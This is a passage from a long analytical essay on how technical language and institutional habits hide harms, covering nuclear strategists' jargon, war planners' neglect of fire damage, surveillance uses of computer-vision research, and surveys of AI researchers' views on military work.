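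As an experiment, she then put her questions in ordinary English, although she had mastered the jargon, and the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. Once she switched to phrases like "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements", they gave her long and elaborate answers. The comparison is informal, but it is good evidence that getting a hearing depended on using the right language, because the speaker, the listeners and the subject stayed much the same while the vocabulary changed.

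Cohn now had a hearing, but she could no longer say what she had come to say. The planners didn't use the word "peace", and anyone who did sounded like an activist. The nearest expression was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance between weapons. She gives an example from an article in the *New Republic* about a world in which every missile carries a single warhead. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo. An attacker who fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 500. The article concluded, "The aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed."

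Cohn describes a sentence claiming that a nuclear attacker ends up "worse off" than its victim, even though a thousand explosions have just devastated the victim's country and the attacker's is untouched. She could make sense of it only when she asked what "worse off" referred to, which was the number of missiles each side had left. If each missile carries one warhead and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile, the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. If each missile carries ten warheads instead, one missile can destroy five, so striking first gives the attacker an advantage, and strategists would say that the arsenal itself creates an "incentive" to start a nuclear war.

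This arithmetic deserves more credit than Cohn gives it. It shows which arsenals would tempt a frightened government to fire first, and someone who cared only about saving lives would want to know that. It was an argument for getting rid of missiles with many warheads. Leaving people out of one calculation does no harm if someone includes them in another. But the strategists told Cohn that questions about people, or about whether the weapons protected anyone, were separate and outside their expertise, and they did not say whose expertise covered them.

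The change in her own thinking alarmed her most. Within a few weeks she had stopped noticing the words. She would spend a day or two excited about a new military argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, then realise with horror that she had been talking as though the moral arguments were not enough. She could go for days without thinking about the people the weapons would burn. An analyst had advised her to learn the technical terms and decide later whether they were relevant, but learning them changed how she would make that decision.

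Cohn sometimes overstates this, as when she writes that it was "physically impossible" to express her concerns. A strategist can say "ten million dead", but during her year with them, people who talked like that lost their standing as experts, which is usually enough to stop people from doing it.

### Whether the words do the work

Cohn blames the language more than the speakers. Her main evidence is that she came to think like the others herself, even though she arrived as an opponent. But she also spent that year among likeable people, enjoyed their attention and got used to a terrible subject, and any of these could have calmed her. Medical students get used to corpses too, and few people would attribute that to the Latin names for organs. Gusterson also grew calmer at Livermore, where people used a different vocabulary.

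As a student at Wellesley in 2016, Colleen Larkin took a class on nuclear politics whose professor began by warning that the technical terms were often euphemisms for killing people. She read Cohn and survivors' accounts of Hiroshima. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025) recalls seeing the vocabulary as a challenge. By 2025 she was a nuclear scholar at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation and had become, as she puts it, "inoculated". She sometimes caught herself feeling irritated with newcomers who recoiled from the jargon.

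If even Cohn's own readers go through the same change, it must be hard to resist. It may also happen to anyone who stays in a field, whatever its vocabulary. There is a selection effect too, because Larkin stayed. A classmate who read the same article and decided to study something else would not be writing essays about nuclear strategy.

Experiments, unlike memoirs, can isolate the effect of wording. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when the same outcome is described as a chance of survival or as a chance of death. Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, applies this finding to *100 Million Lives*, a 1962 book that argued for more accurate nuclear weapons. The book put the American population at 195 million, so Eden points out that the same plan would have had less appeal under a title beginning *Half the Population Dead*. Bandura's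 shock experiment showed that wording can also affect conduct.

Words can change judgements, but the volunteers in such studies are given a description once and have little other information. A strategist who has said "countervalue attack" for twenty years knows that it means destroying cities, and the phrase may no longer make that seem milder to them. "Collateral damage" now sounds sinister to most people because they have learned what it stands for. The experiments are therefore more informative about voters, and perhaps about a president who hears a briefing once a year, than about the specialists Cohn studied.

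Cohn doubted that plainer words would help much. "Limited nuclear war" is a soothing phrase, but it also names a model in which calm leaders know exactly what has hit them and retaliate in exact proportion. Communications never fail, and no field commander panics while losing a battle. A strategist could call such a war "mass murder" and still believe the model. Cohn reads the psychologist Steven Kull's interviews with strategists in the 1980s as showing that some of them knew their models did not match the world. They kept using the models because "other people" believed in them, but when Kull asked who those people were, they could not say.

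She also suspected that governments decide which weapons to build for different reasons, and that the strategists' language is a "gloss" added afterwards. This fits what Theodore Taylor remembered of the 1950s, when designers thought of a bomb first and suggested a target later. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of her article, because if the language only justifies decisions already made, changing how strategists think will not change the arsenal. Nearly four decades later, Larkin still lists among the questions for future research whether the gloss distorts policy and whether sanitized language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

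Cohn gives good evidence that the language affected speakers' standing and fairly good evidence that it affected their attention, but she does not trace any weapon or target to it. I also think that blaming the language understates the speakers' responsibility.

 It was people, after all, who treated plain English as a sign of stupidity, and they could have stopped.

### The fire that planners left out

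In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Eden, a historian at Stanford University, asks why American planners spent half a century predicting the damage from nuclear blast but left out the damage from fire, even though everyone involved knew that Hiroshima had burned.

Isegoria's blog post *City on fire* (2004) reprints passages from Eden's work that describe the effects of a 300-kiloton bomb. The bomb first releases more than 95% of its energy as intense light, which heats the surrounding air into a fireball. The fireball expands and drives out a wall of compressed air, called the blast wave, which crushes buildings. The heat sets fire to paper, curtains and wood over a much wider area, and the blast helps the fires spread by breaking buildings open and scattering burning material. Within minutes the separate fires merge. The hot air above them rises and sucks in cooler air from the edges, which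 produces hurricane-force winds and makes the fire hotter still. Scientists call the result a mass fire or firestorm.

Eden's worked example is a 300-kiloton explosion 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. The bomb is about twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and many modern warheads are at least as large. At Pentagon City, less than a mile away, the blast would raise the air pressure by 36 pounds per square inch, roughly what people directly under the Hiroshima bomb experienced. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents, summarises the comparison: blast would wreck the Pentagon and the buildings near it, but fire would cover a far larger area, about 40 to 65 square miles. Almost nobody within that area, which has a radius of 3.5 to 4.6 miles, would survive.

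A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency estimated that fire damage reaches two to five times as far as blast damage. Area grows with the square of distance, so fire would cover four to twenty-five times as much ground. In the Pentagon example, this would put the blast area between 2 and 16 square miles. The range is wide because the result depends on the bomb, the weather and the threshold for counting a building as damaged. Eden's own "very conservative estimate" is that counting fire would double the damage.

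### How blast became the thing to measure

Eden attributes the omission to what she calls organisational frames. In her book's definition, quoted by the historian of technology Thomas Hughes, a frame determines "what counts as problems, how problems are represented", which strategies people use to solve them and what limits they place on a solution. The officers and engineers who predicted nuclear damage had a blast frame. They recruited people, collected data and wrote procedures for predicting blast damage, and each of these made the next step in the same direction easier, so nobody had to forbid them to study fire.

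Nuclear war planners' focus on blast damage began with the US Air Force's belief in precision bombing. To destroy a particular factory, an air force needs to know how much pressure will bring the building down, so it hires people who can work that out. After the war, American surveyors went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki with instructions to measure blast. The physicist Harold Brode (2005) notes in *Book Review on Fire* that the surveyors complained in several reports that fire damage made the blast damage harder to assess. Civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shocks then helped design the method for choosing targets, but no comparable experts on fire took part.

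By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence analysts were using a system of "vulnerability numbers" to predict blast damage to targets with considerable accuracy. Nuclear tests gave them better data for the system. For a test in Nevada on 17 March 1953, crews made a house highly resistant to fire before the bomb destroyed it, so that flames would not spoil the measurements. The physicist Theodore Postol later marvelled that everything at these tests had burned down while the analysts were worrying about nails (quoted in Cunningham's 2005 review of Eden's book).

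The precaution with the house was sensible, since an experimenter who wants to measure one effect tries to exclude others. But after ten years of such experiments, the planners had excellent data on blast and hardly any on fire, and fire seemed unpredictable. Brode spent the first few decades of his career on blast. He agrees with Eden that the first plans might have been different if anyone had put the same effort into studying fire.

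The nuclear planners had even less chance than NASA's engineers of discovering their errors. They never fought the war they were planning, so they could not learn from its results that their damage figures were too low.

### Objections from the top

Secrecy kept most outsiders away from the calculations, but some powerful insiders noticed that they counted blast damage and left out fire. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would probably cause a firestorm out to four miles, and they briefed officials up to President Truman. In 1960 a new joint planning staff under the head of the Strategic Air Command produced the first unified American plan for nuclear war. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, worried that counting only blast made the military ask for too many weapons. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told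 fellow officers "it is certain that there will be many firestorms". George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, made the same criticism in writing to President Eisenhower, who said the briefing had "frightened the devil out of me".

These men had more authority than any dissenter at Livermore, but they changed nothing. Eisenhower and Gates were about to leave office, and Burke was easy to discount because the Navy resented Air Force control of the plan. In June 1961 the planning staff replied in a study of damage criteria. The staff argued that the spread of a fire depends on many local conditions and that firestorms "may or may not occur". They cited Nagasaki, where they believed there had been no firestorm.

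The reply had some merit. If a general needs to be sure of destroying an airfield, it makes sense to count only the effects that are certain and treat the rest as a bonus. Civilians with no stake in Air Force methods also found fire hard to predict. The Office of Technology Assessment's report *The Effects of Nuclear War*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, states that researchers had studied mass fires intensely and still had "no basis for estimating" how likely they were.

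Eden's answer draws on Brode and Postol, who thought the sceptics were working at the wrong scale. A large nuclear weapon starts a huge number of fires at once over many square miles. The result depends mainly on how much air those fires heat together, and the details of any one street make little difference. The sceptics pictured a fire spreading from building to building, which a wide street or a shower of rain might stop. In 1983 Brode and a colleague, Richard Small, reported to the Defense Nuclear Agency that predictions of fire damage could be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions". Eden and Postol also dispute the claim about Nagasaki, arguing that the city did have a mass fire and that its sloping valley acted like a fireplace and its flue.

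Brode's team worked out a way to include fire damage in the vulnerability numbers and won over some insiders. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, ended the research. He still thought fire was unpredictable, but he also told Eden that "fire is gravy", meaning that the planners did not need it because the attack was already devastating enough.

Colley's remark shows how leaving fire out of damage calculations could be both cautious and reckless. The omission gives a safe minimum for an officer who must guarantee that a target is destroyed, but the same figure is far too low for a president who wants to know how many civilians an attack would kill. It also misleads anyone deciding how many weapons to buy. Eden (2004) argues in *City on Fire* that planners who counted only blast were able to demand a much larger arsenal than they needed.

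That last step is less secure than the others because it assumes that the damage calculations determined how many bombs were bought. If Cohn is right that strategic reasoning often justifies decisions made on other grounds, planners who included fire damage might still have asked for just as many bombs, either by finding more targets or by demanding more certain destruction of the old ones.

### How far to trust Eden's account

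In *Book Review on Fire* (2005), Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at King's College London, objects to the Pentagon example. He apologised for using the wrong bomb and the wrong height when he attacked it in an earlier review, but he kept a narrower complaint. He argues that a fair comparison of two explosions should scale the height with the cube root of the power. The Hiroshima bomb went off at about 1,800 feet, so a bomb twenty times as powerful should explode about 2.7 times as high, at roughly 5,000 feet, where its blast would damage a wider area than in Eden's example.

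Brode replies that an attacker might well choose a height of 1,500 feet for the Pentagon, which has several floors underground. Both can be right, because that height is plausible for the Pentagon but makes the example a poor guide to how blast and fire compare in general. Zimmerman accepts that very large weapons do most of their damage over wide areas by fire, so the disagreement is more about the size of the gap between fire and blast damage than about whether there is one.

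Gusterson, who also studies weapons scientists, argued in his review of the book that Eden should not have sided with Brode, since other fire experts disputed his results. Eden answers that she had meant to stay neutral until Brode and Postol persuaded her. A friend then convinced her that people can go on arguing about a question that the evidence has settled. Nobody can run the decisive test, because the 1963 treaty ended nuclear explosions in the open air. But her main finding holds even if Brode was somewhat overconfident. Planners who considered fire damage uncertain could have published a range, but they instead entered zero, a prediction that was almost certainly wrong.

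Self-interest is harder to rule out. The Air Force gained from a method that called for more weapons, and one of Burr's documents fits this explanation well. In a 1957 letter, Captain John Morse, an assistant to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study which found that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted "bonus" effects. According to Morse, the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. Morse mentions fallout rather than fire, so the letter does not prove that anyone hid the facts about fire. Eden argues against explaining the neglect of fire by organisational interests, and Brode, who worked on these problems for decades, would like to think he was "too much a part of the process to have missed a conspiracy". Perhaps the frame explains why the engineers had no figures for fire in 1960, and self-interest helps explain why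 their superiors were in no hurry to get them.

### A softened harm and a missing one

In 1988 someone told Eden about a military briefing on the nuclear war plan. An officer was quickly showing slides of the percentage of each type of target that the attack would destroy. An audience member asked, "How many people do you kill?" The officer answered, "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations," and continued the briefing.

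The answer is a euphemism, and the questioner evidently saw through it. Cohn also heard what was wrong with "clean bomb" as soon as she arrived, before she had any training. A euphemism makes a harm the speaker already knows about sound milder, so a blunt question can expose the harm. But if the officer had given an honest number, it would probably have come from calculations that left out fire, and neither the officer nor the questioner would have noticed. Technical framing had kept part of the harm from being counted, and only someone who knew a good deal about explosions could have asked about the missing part. Likewise, any reader can object when a computer-vision paper calls people "objects", but only a specialist would notice that nobody had made a particular measurement.

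Squeamishness does not explain why the planners left out fire either. Hughes suggested that they might have found it too horrible to think about, but Eden looked for signs of this and found none. They were already planning to kill tens of millions of people, and fire did not seem to trouble them more than blast. The men who wanted to include fire were no more squeamish. In their 1983 report, Brode and Small considered the effect of adding fire to an attack on a city of a million or more inhabitants, and concluded that it "can only complete the job more effectively".

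## How machine-learning papers describe uses

Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Its researchers publish most of their work, so outsiders can study how they write about it. Outsiders can also trace who used the work, because patent applicants cite the research they draw on. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) used these citations to link more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the field's most influential meeting, to more than 23,000 patents. The papers date from 1990 to 2020. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025 with much the same figures, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which reprints the publisher's press release.

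### What the technology looks at

Six people, some computer-vision specialists and some from other fields, read 100 pairs of documents line by line, each pair consisting of a paper and a patent that cites it. For every document, they noted the most specific kind of human data that the technology extracts. Of the papers, 35 dealt with body parts, most often faces, and 36 with whole bodies, typically of people walking, shopping or attending an event. Another 18 dealt with places where people live and work, such as homes, offices and streets. Nine mentioned only "images" or "objects" and did not say whether these included people. One dealt only with non-human data. The patents were similar, and 65 dealt with bodies or body parts.

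The team sampled only papers cited in patents, so these figures would leave out research such as a method for classifying galaxies that no company ever used.

Whether the figures describe surveillance depends on the definition. Kalluri and colleagues define it broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to a person, so a camera that makes a car brake for a pedestrian counts. In 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, co-author Luca Soldaini defends this definition by pointing out that such cars collect pictures of pedestrians without their consent, and that police have asked for the footage as evidence. He is right that a safety feature can produce a record of who was on the street, although an ordinary dashboard camera makes the same record without AI.

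Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counted a narrower category of papers, those on algorithms that someone could use to monitor individuals or groups, such as facial recognition. They noted that these algorithms also often serve harmless purposes, like tagging people in photos.

Kalluri's team had a program search all the patents for words that suggest surveillance. A paper counted as used in surveillance patents if any patent citing it contained any of these words. Among papers cited by patents, 50% of those from the 1990s met this test, compared with 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by patents also grew, from 664 to 2,327, so the number that met the test rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of that rise comes from the 3.5-fold growth in papers cited by patents. The increase in the share that met the test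 contributes a further factor of about 1.6.

Even the smaller factor is uncertain, because the list of words is broad. It includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "license plate", but also "hand", "man", "office" and "recommend". The team did check ten patents for each word, and dropped "store" because it usually referred to computer memory. Still, a patent on photocopiers could easily mention an office, and a paper that twenty patents cite qualifies if just one of them uses a listed word.

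The same problem affects the claim that surveillance is a norm across the field. The team found that for 74% of institutions and 83% of countries, most papers used in patents were used in surveillance patents. Criteria this broad would produce high percentages almost everywhere. The hand-coded sample is much better evidence because people read those documents.

### From "person sitting" to a border patrol

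Many of the documents call people objects. One paper says it "will simply use the term objects" for both things and human body parts. A patent refers to "objects such as people and vehicles". Another paper, about a surveillance system that watches people, vehicles and animals, uses "moving object" for all of them.

The word "object" has a technical reason behind it. A program that draws boxes around things in a photograph does the same calculation for a person as for a bicycle, and a method that works on both is more useful than one that works on only one. Specialists also know that people are among the objects, much as Cohn's strategists knew what "collateral damage" meant. But someone who reads about objects all day has little reason to consider what changes when the object is a person. Myra Cheng, who co-wrote the study, told 404 Media that the habit makes it easier to separate a method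 from its consequences for people. That is plausible, though the team studied documents and did not ask any researchers whether the word affected their thinking.

Paper 5 in the hand-coded sample presents an improvement in classifying objects, and its text does not mention people. However, the classes shown in its first figure include "person", "people" and "person sitting". These labels are in three-point type, about a quarter of the size of ordinary print. A reader who only searched the text would therefore miss that the method can identify people.

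Patent 5 in the same sample lists, among other applications, helping with "automated patrol of large uncontrolled border crossing areas", such as the borders of the United States with Canada and Mexico. The team drew its papers and patents in pairs, so Patent 5 presumably cites Paper 5, although the study never states this outright. The sitting person whom the paper's classifier should label correctly could, in the patent's application, be someone resting while crossing a border whom the border authorities want to find.

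In the 2023 version of the study, the team counted words in paper titles and found that they became more explicit. Typical title words of the 1990s were "shape", "edge" and "surfaces", while those of the 2010s included "action" and "person". Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, announced that the field's language had increasingly adapted to hide surveillance, but the 2023 version does not establish this, because its readers collected examples of evasive wording as they came across them and did not count them.

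### What a patent proves

Research used in a surveillance patent has not necessarily been used for surveillance, because someone can patent a system and never build it. Patent lawyers also have good reason to list every application they can think of, since adding a sentence about borders takes little effort. Kalluri and colleagues say they study the uses that papers and patents report, so their findings don't show how many cameras anyone installed or what happened to the people those cameras filmed.

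The patents are better evidence of what people could foresee. In new fields, a patent typically appears three or four years after the paper it cites. If someone drafting a patent could connect object classification with border patrols that soon, the connection was not very hard to make. Some researchers had made such connections themselves. One paper in the sample lists "people monitoring in public areas" and "identity assessment for security and safety" among the applications of its method, with no sign of unease.

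### Values in influential papers

Several of the same people had earlier studied machine learning as a whole. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They marked whatever the writers presented as a merit and found 59 values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalize in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

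The team also checked how the papers justified their projects. Sixty-eight of the hundred papers mentioned no societal need. Seventeen mentioned one without explaining how the research would meet it, and only four made a rigorous case that it would. Two papers mentioned possible harms from the work, and only one of those discussed them.

Researchers cite a method when they can apply it to many problems, so the most cited papers are probably more general than most and have less to say about any particular use. Conferences also limit the length of papers, and a paragraph about misuse leaves less room for results. Researchers who don't mention harm in a paper may still have thought about it. Gusterson's weapons designers had considered the ethics of their work, but their technical reports didn't show it.

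For newcomers, however, the published papers matter more than their writers' private thoughts. A doctoral student who reads the hundred most admired papers to see what a good one looks like will learn to report performance, and that nobody minds if a paper leaves out harm.

The newest of these papers date from 2019. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses software to look for values in abstracts from several branches of computer science. But an abstract is an unlikely place to discuss misuse, and when Birhane and colleagues tried automatic labelling, they found that it favours the values that are easiest to spot. Nobody appears to have repeated their count of papers that mention harm.

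### "I didn't make the gun"

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Outside the largest companies, developers tend to assemble AI products from parts that other people made. A camera system that detects intruders at a power plant might begin as an academic paper, then become a free model that anyone can download, and finally reach the plant through a contractor who adapts it to the cameras there. The interviewees readily agreed that such systems could do harm, but they thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always someone further up or down the supply chain.

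One academic who had developed a general procedure for optimizing models called its applications "potentially endless". When the interviewer asked whether any of them worried him, he could think only of ways people can abuse any machine learning. An interviewee whose work was similarly far from the end use compared it to making equipment that produces pipe, which a customer then uses for gun barrels, and said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

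Nearer the middle of the development chain, an engineer built machine translation demonstrations from existing components. He knew translations could be biased and expected the next engineer to know it too. He held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible.

These answers are partly right. Someone who publishes an optimization procedure has no list of its users and no power over them. Modular design lets engineers use a part without knowing how everything else works, and large software would be very hard to build without it. But the habit spreads from code to customers. An engineer who is used to ignoring the inside of a colleague's module can easily come to ignore the people who end up using the software.

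Distance from the customer does not explain every case. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients worked close enough to the users to have met them. But programme managers handled the conversations with users, and he was glad that this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The company was changing its procedures so that he would be involved even less. He worried about security flaws, which would have made the company look bad, and about its dependence on Facebook's headsets. So he could think about matters outside his own code, but the arrangement directed his attention to the ones that threatened the business.

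Engineers tend to regard product managers as the people who decide. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers who worked with generative AI and surveyed 303 people in such jobs. The managers saw their role as upholding standards that senior leaders had set, rather than as gatekeeping. Where leaders were committed and the organisation had clear principles, some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely. Organisations with committed leaders may well differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the leaders made the difference. But it suggests that a question about uses can pass from the engineer to a manager and then to an executive. The executive may not know the answer either, as Amodei did not when Bloomberg asked about Minab.

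### The shelter of basic research

University researchers can also avoid thinking about uses by calling their work basic, which usually means that it has no particular application in view. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined calls for grant proposals that the US Department of Defense addressed to AI researchers between 2007 and 2023. They argue that calls for basic research still enlist scientists in the military's plans. In Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia's summary of the argument, the label serves as a moral shelter. Under the criteria in some calls, a proposal could earn credit for building lasting ties between academics and the department, or for preparing students to join "the defense workforce".

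The calls are good evidence of what the department wanted from its money but weaker evidence of what it got, because professors often add a paragraph to please a funder and then study what they had already planned to study. Still, applicants have to read the call to write a decent application, so a computer scientist who has promised to train students for the defence workforce has some reason to expect that the army might find a use for the results.

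It is harder to establish whether scientists experience the label as a shelter. "Shelter" implies that they have doubts and want protection from them, and grant calls contain no information about that. Some may have no such doubts, because they believe a theorem about learning has no more to do with war than one about prime numbers.

### A question on a form

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harms. Birhane and colleagues record the complaint that these statements were merely a "bureaucratic constraint". The following year the conference replaced the statement with a checklist.

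One item on the checklist is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Authors choose an answer and give a short justification. Examples of harm in the guidelines include disinformation, surveillance and unfair treatment of particular groups. According to the guidelines, the conference expects many papers to be "foundational research and not tied to particular applications", but authors should point out any "direct path" to a harmful application.

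The justifications vary. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) says that such abstract questions are unlikely to affect society for good or ill, which seems reasonable. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which presents a test of how well AI can verify scientific research, gives only one sentence: "We don't see negative societal impact in this work." But a journal that trusted an unreliable checker could reject sound papers. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) compares models that predict the time until an event such as a death. Its checklist says the work has no "obvious or inherent / direct links to potential harms", but life insurers and employers might be very interested in such predictions. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) gives a fuller answer. It says that no immediate harm is expected, but refers the reader to a section on future risks from AI systems that learn to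 use tools.

Four answers are too few to show how common each kind is, but they suggest what authors think will satisfy a reviewer. The phrase "direct path" makes that easy. A general method hardly ever has a direct path to harm, because somebody else must first turn it into a product. The academic with the optimization procedure could honestly have reported no direct path, and so could Paper 5. The conference asks authors to consider how their work might be used, then gives them the same reason for stopping that Widder and Nafus heard in their interviews. A stricter rule would have drawbacks too, since a theorist who has to imagine misuses for a theorem will probably produce boilerplate.

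Nobody seems to have measured whether the statement or the checklist changed any research. Repeating the 2021 count would not settle this, because authors must now answer a question about harm. More papers are bound to mention harm as a result, and the increase might only reflect that requirement. Projects that researchers dropped or redesigned after considering the question would be much better evidence, but the dropped ones are hard to find because they don't produce papers.

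### Whether researchers could have known

Many researchers would reply that nobody can foresee how others will use a method. Birhane and colleagues list this as a standard argument in the field, along with the claim that effects on society are outside a machine-learning researcher's expertise. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI researchers are often unaware that their work may shape combat, though they mention this in passing and do not measure it.

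Researchers can foresee the kinds of use their work might have much more easily than particular uses. Nobody who worked on image classification in 2012 could have named the military systems of 2026, but someone who writes a program to follow a walking person from one camera to the next knows that somebody will want to use it to follow people. Even when work sounds innocent, its uses can be fairly easy to foresee. Kalluri's team found surveillance patents citing papers on background subtraction, which separates whatever moves in a video from whatever stays still. With a fixed camera, that is most of what it takes to notice an intruder. It is much harder to foresee the uses of other topics on the same list, such as computer graphics.

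Researchers are also more willing to predict benefits than harms. Of the hundred influential papers, 32 mentioned a need in society and two mentioned a possible harm. If the difficulty of prediction were the only cause, researchers would be equally reluctant to mention both, so part of the gap must come from the purpose of a paper, which is to persuade reviewers that the work deserves publication.

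Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that the gap between civilian and military applications is unusually small in AI, so armies can easily repurpose civilian advances. If that is right, military use is easy to foresee, because almost any advance might have one. But this prediction doesn't much help a researcher choose between two projects, because it applies to both. A researcher who took it seriously would have to either accept that some military use was likely whatever they worked on or leave the field.

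### Leaving vision research, or staying to argue

Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a fast and widely used program for detecting objects in images, announced in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because of its military applications and its effects on privacy. This was exit, in Hirschman's sense, by someone whose work was about as general as the pipe-making equipment. YOLO remained available, however, and other developers have kept releasing new versions.

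The announcement of the AI for Peace workshop (2026) lists Redmon and Widder among the invited speakers. The workshop took place in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026 as part of ICLR, another of the main machine-learning conferences. Its organisers complained that these conferences had no formal space for researchers to discuss the use of their work in weapons. Gusterson had found the same lack at Livermore, where secrecy made it worse. AI researchers have always been able to discuss the subject informally, and presumably some have. A workshop lets them discuss it in front of colleagues, although most who attend are probably already worried about it.

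In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia borrow the term "implicated subject" from the scholar Michael Rothberg, who uses it for people who contribute to a harmful system or benefit from it without controlling it or doing the harm themselves. The term lets them discuss a researcher's part in weapons development without first deciding whether the researcher is guilty. They advise colleagues who cannot avoid military funding to examine how their research serves military plans and to look for "possible ways to sabotage them through collective direct action". They also recommend unions, petitions and strikes, and acknowledge that such actions are riskier for a foreign student than for a tenured professor.

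They think researchers should start by "combating the denial of our implication". That remedy doesn't fit most of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed, who did not deny the harm. The interviewee with the pipe-making equipment knew about the guns and wanted to know how someone in that position could stop them. Employees of a company that sells to an army could at least try a petition or a strike. But when an academic posts a general method publicly online, a weapons manufacturer can download it even if the academic turns down every defence grant.

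## What AI researchers and lab staff say in surveys

The 27 developers Widder and Nafus interviewed explained their reasoning well, but the group is too small to show how common that reasoning is. Surveys reach thousands of people, though their results are easy to misread because people often quote a figure for noticing a harm, disapproving of it or speaking up about it as though it covered all three. For example, a researcher at a frontier lab who comes across a news story about an army using the lab's model to rank targets may skip the story, read it and see nothing wrong, or think the use very wrong and never mention it at work.

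### Opposition to military work in 2019

Disapproval is the easiest thing to ask about in a survey. The usual baseline is *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues. In September and October 2019, they contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered. Their funders included the Open Philanthropy Project and the Minerva Research Initiative, through which the US Defense Department funds social science.

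Each respondent saw two uses of AI, chosen at random from lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and military logistics. They then said whether they would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on them. Autonomous weapons drew strong opposition from 58%, surveillance from 20% and logistics from 6%. On average, respondents slightly favoured work on logistics. Most therefore objected to software that kills people directly rather than to military work as such, although logistics software also helps to kill people when it is used to deliver ammunition.

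CSET found a similar pattern in 2020 when it surveyed AI professionals in the United States about working with the Defense Department. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, respondents were more opposed to battlefield applications than to others. The CSET report's title suggests the range of opinion about such work, from "cool projects" to "expanding the efficiency of the murderous American war machine".

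Zhang's three applications don't include the case that matters most for frontier labs, which is a general model sold to armies as well as to other customers. The hypothetical researcher who taught Claude to read long documents has not worked on an autonomous weapon, and could strongly oppose such weapons while pointing out that an officer still approves each target. Someone could therefore have been in the 58% in 2019 and feel comfortable working at Anthropic in 2026.

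Respondents were also wary of the military as an institution. Zhang and colleagues asked how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. Most of these researchers (59%) supported Google's 2018 decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, and 9% opposed it.

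Of 13 problems that companies and governments might need to manage, the researchers rated the risks of competition between the United States and China the least important, at 1.77 out of 3. The public rated it 2.52. The researchers' low rating seems at odds with how people in AI now talk. The lab researchers Jasmine Sun spoke to often pointed to what rivals would do, so either opinion has changed or the survey question didn't fully capture it. Zhang and colleagues suspect the wording of their question, because researchers may have thought the danger was real but doubted that careful management would reduce it.

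Nobody knows how much the 83% who did not respond would have changed the results. People who care about ethics may be more likely to answer a survey about it, which would inflate the opposition. But even if no nonrespondent strongly objected to autonomous weapons, about one in ten of the researchers contacted still would. Respondents were also more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities, and 91% of respondents were men. Product teams at companies rarely publish at these conferences, so the sample probably contains few of the people who work closest to customers.

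### A job seeker's strong concern

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students in Canada and the United States, comes closer to measuring conduct because it asks about job applications. Students choose from four statements about their labour being put to military use. In the first, they are not concerned. In the second, they are slightly concerned and would avoid teams that directly supply the military. In the third, they are concerned and would also avoid teams that might supply it indirectly. In the fourth, they are strongly concerned and would not apply to any company with military contracts. Each student picks one statement for themselves and one for most job seekers in the field.

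Asking students to choose a statement for themselves and one for everyone else is a clever idea. Designers at Livermore repeatedly told Gusterson that they had thought about ethics and their colleagues had not, and this format could reveal the same mistake among students who have not yet started work. If most students choose a stronger statement for themselves than for everyone else, many of them are wrong about one another, and each may keep quiet for fear that no one else minds.

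The statements also have a drawback, because each one pairs a level of concern with a matching action. A student who is deeply troubled by military work but would apply anyway has no statement to choose and can only explain this in a comment. That student may be typical of people who join a frontier lab with misgivings, and surveys that pair concern with refusal will tend to miss such people.

### What comes to mind without a prompt

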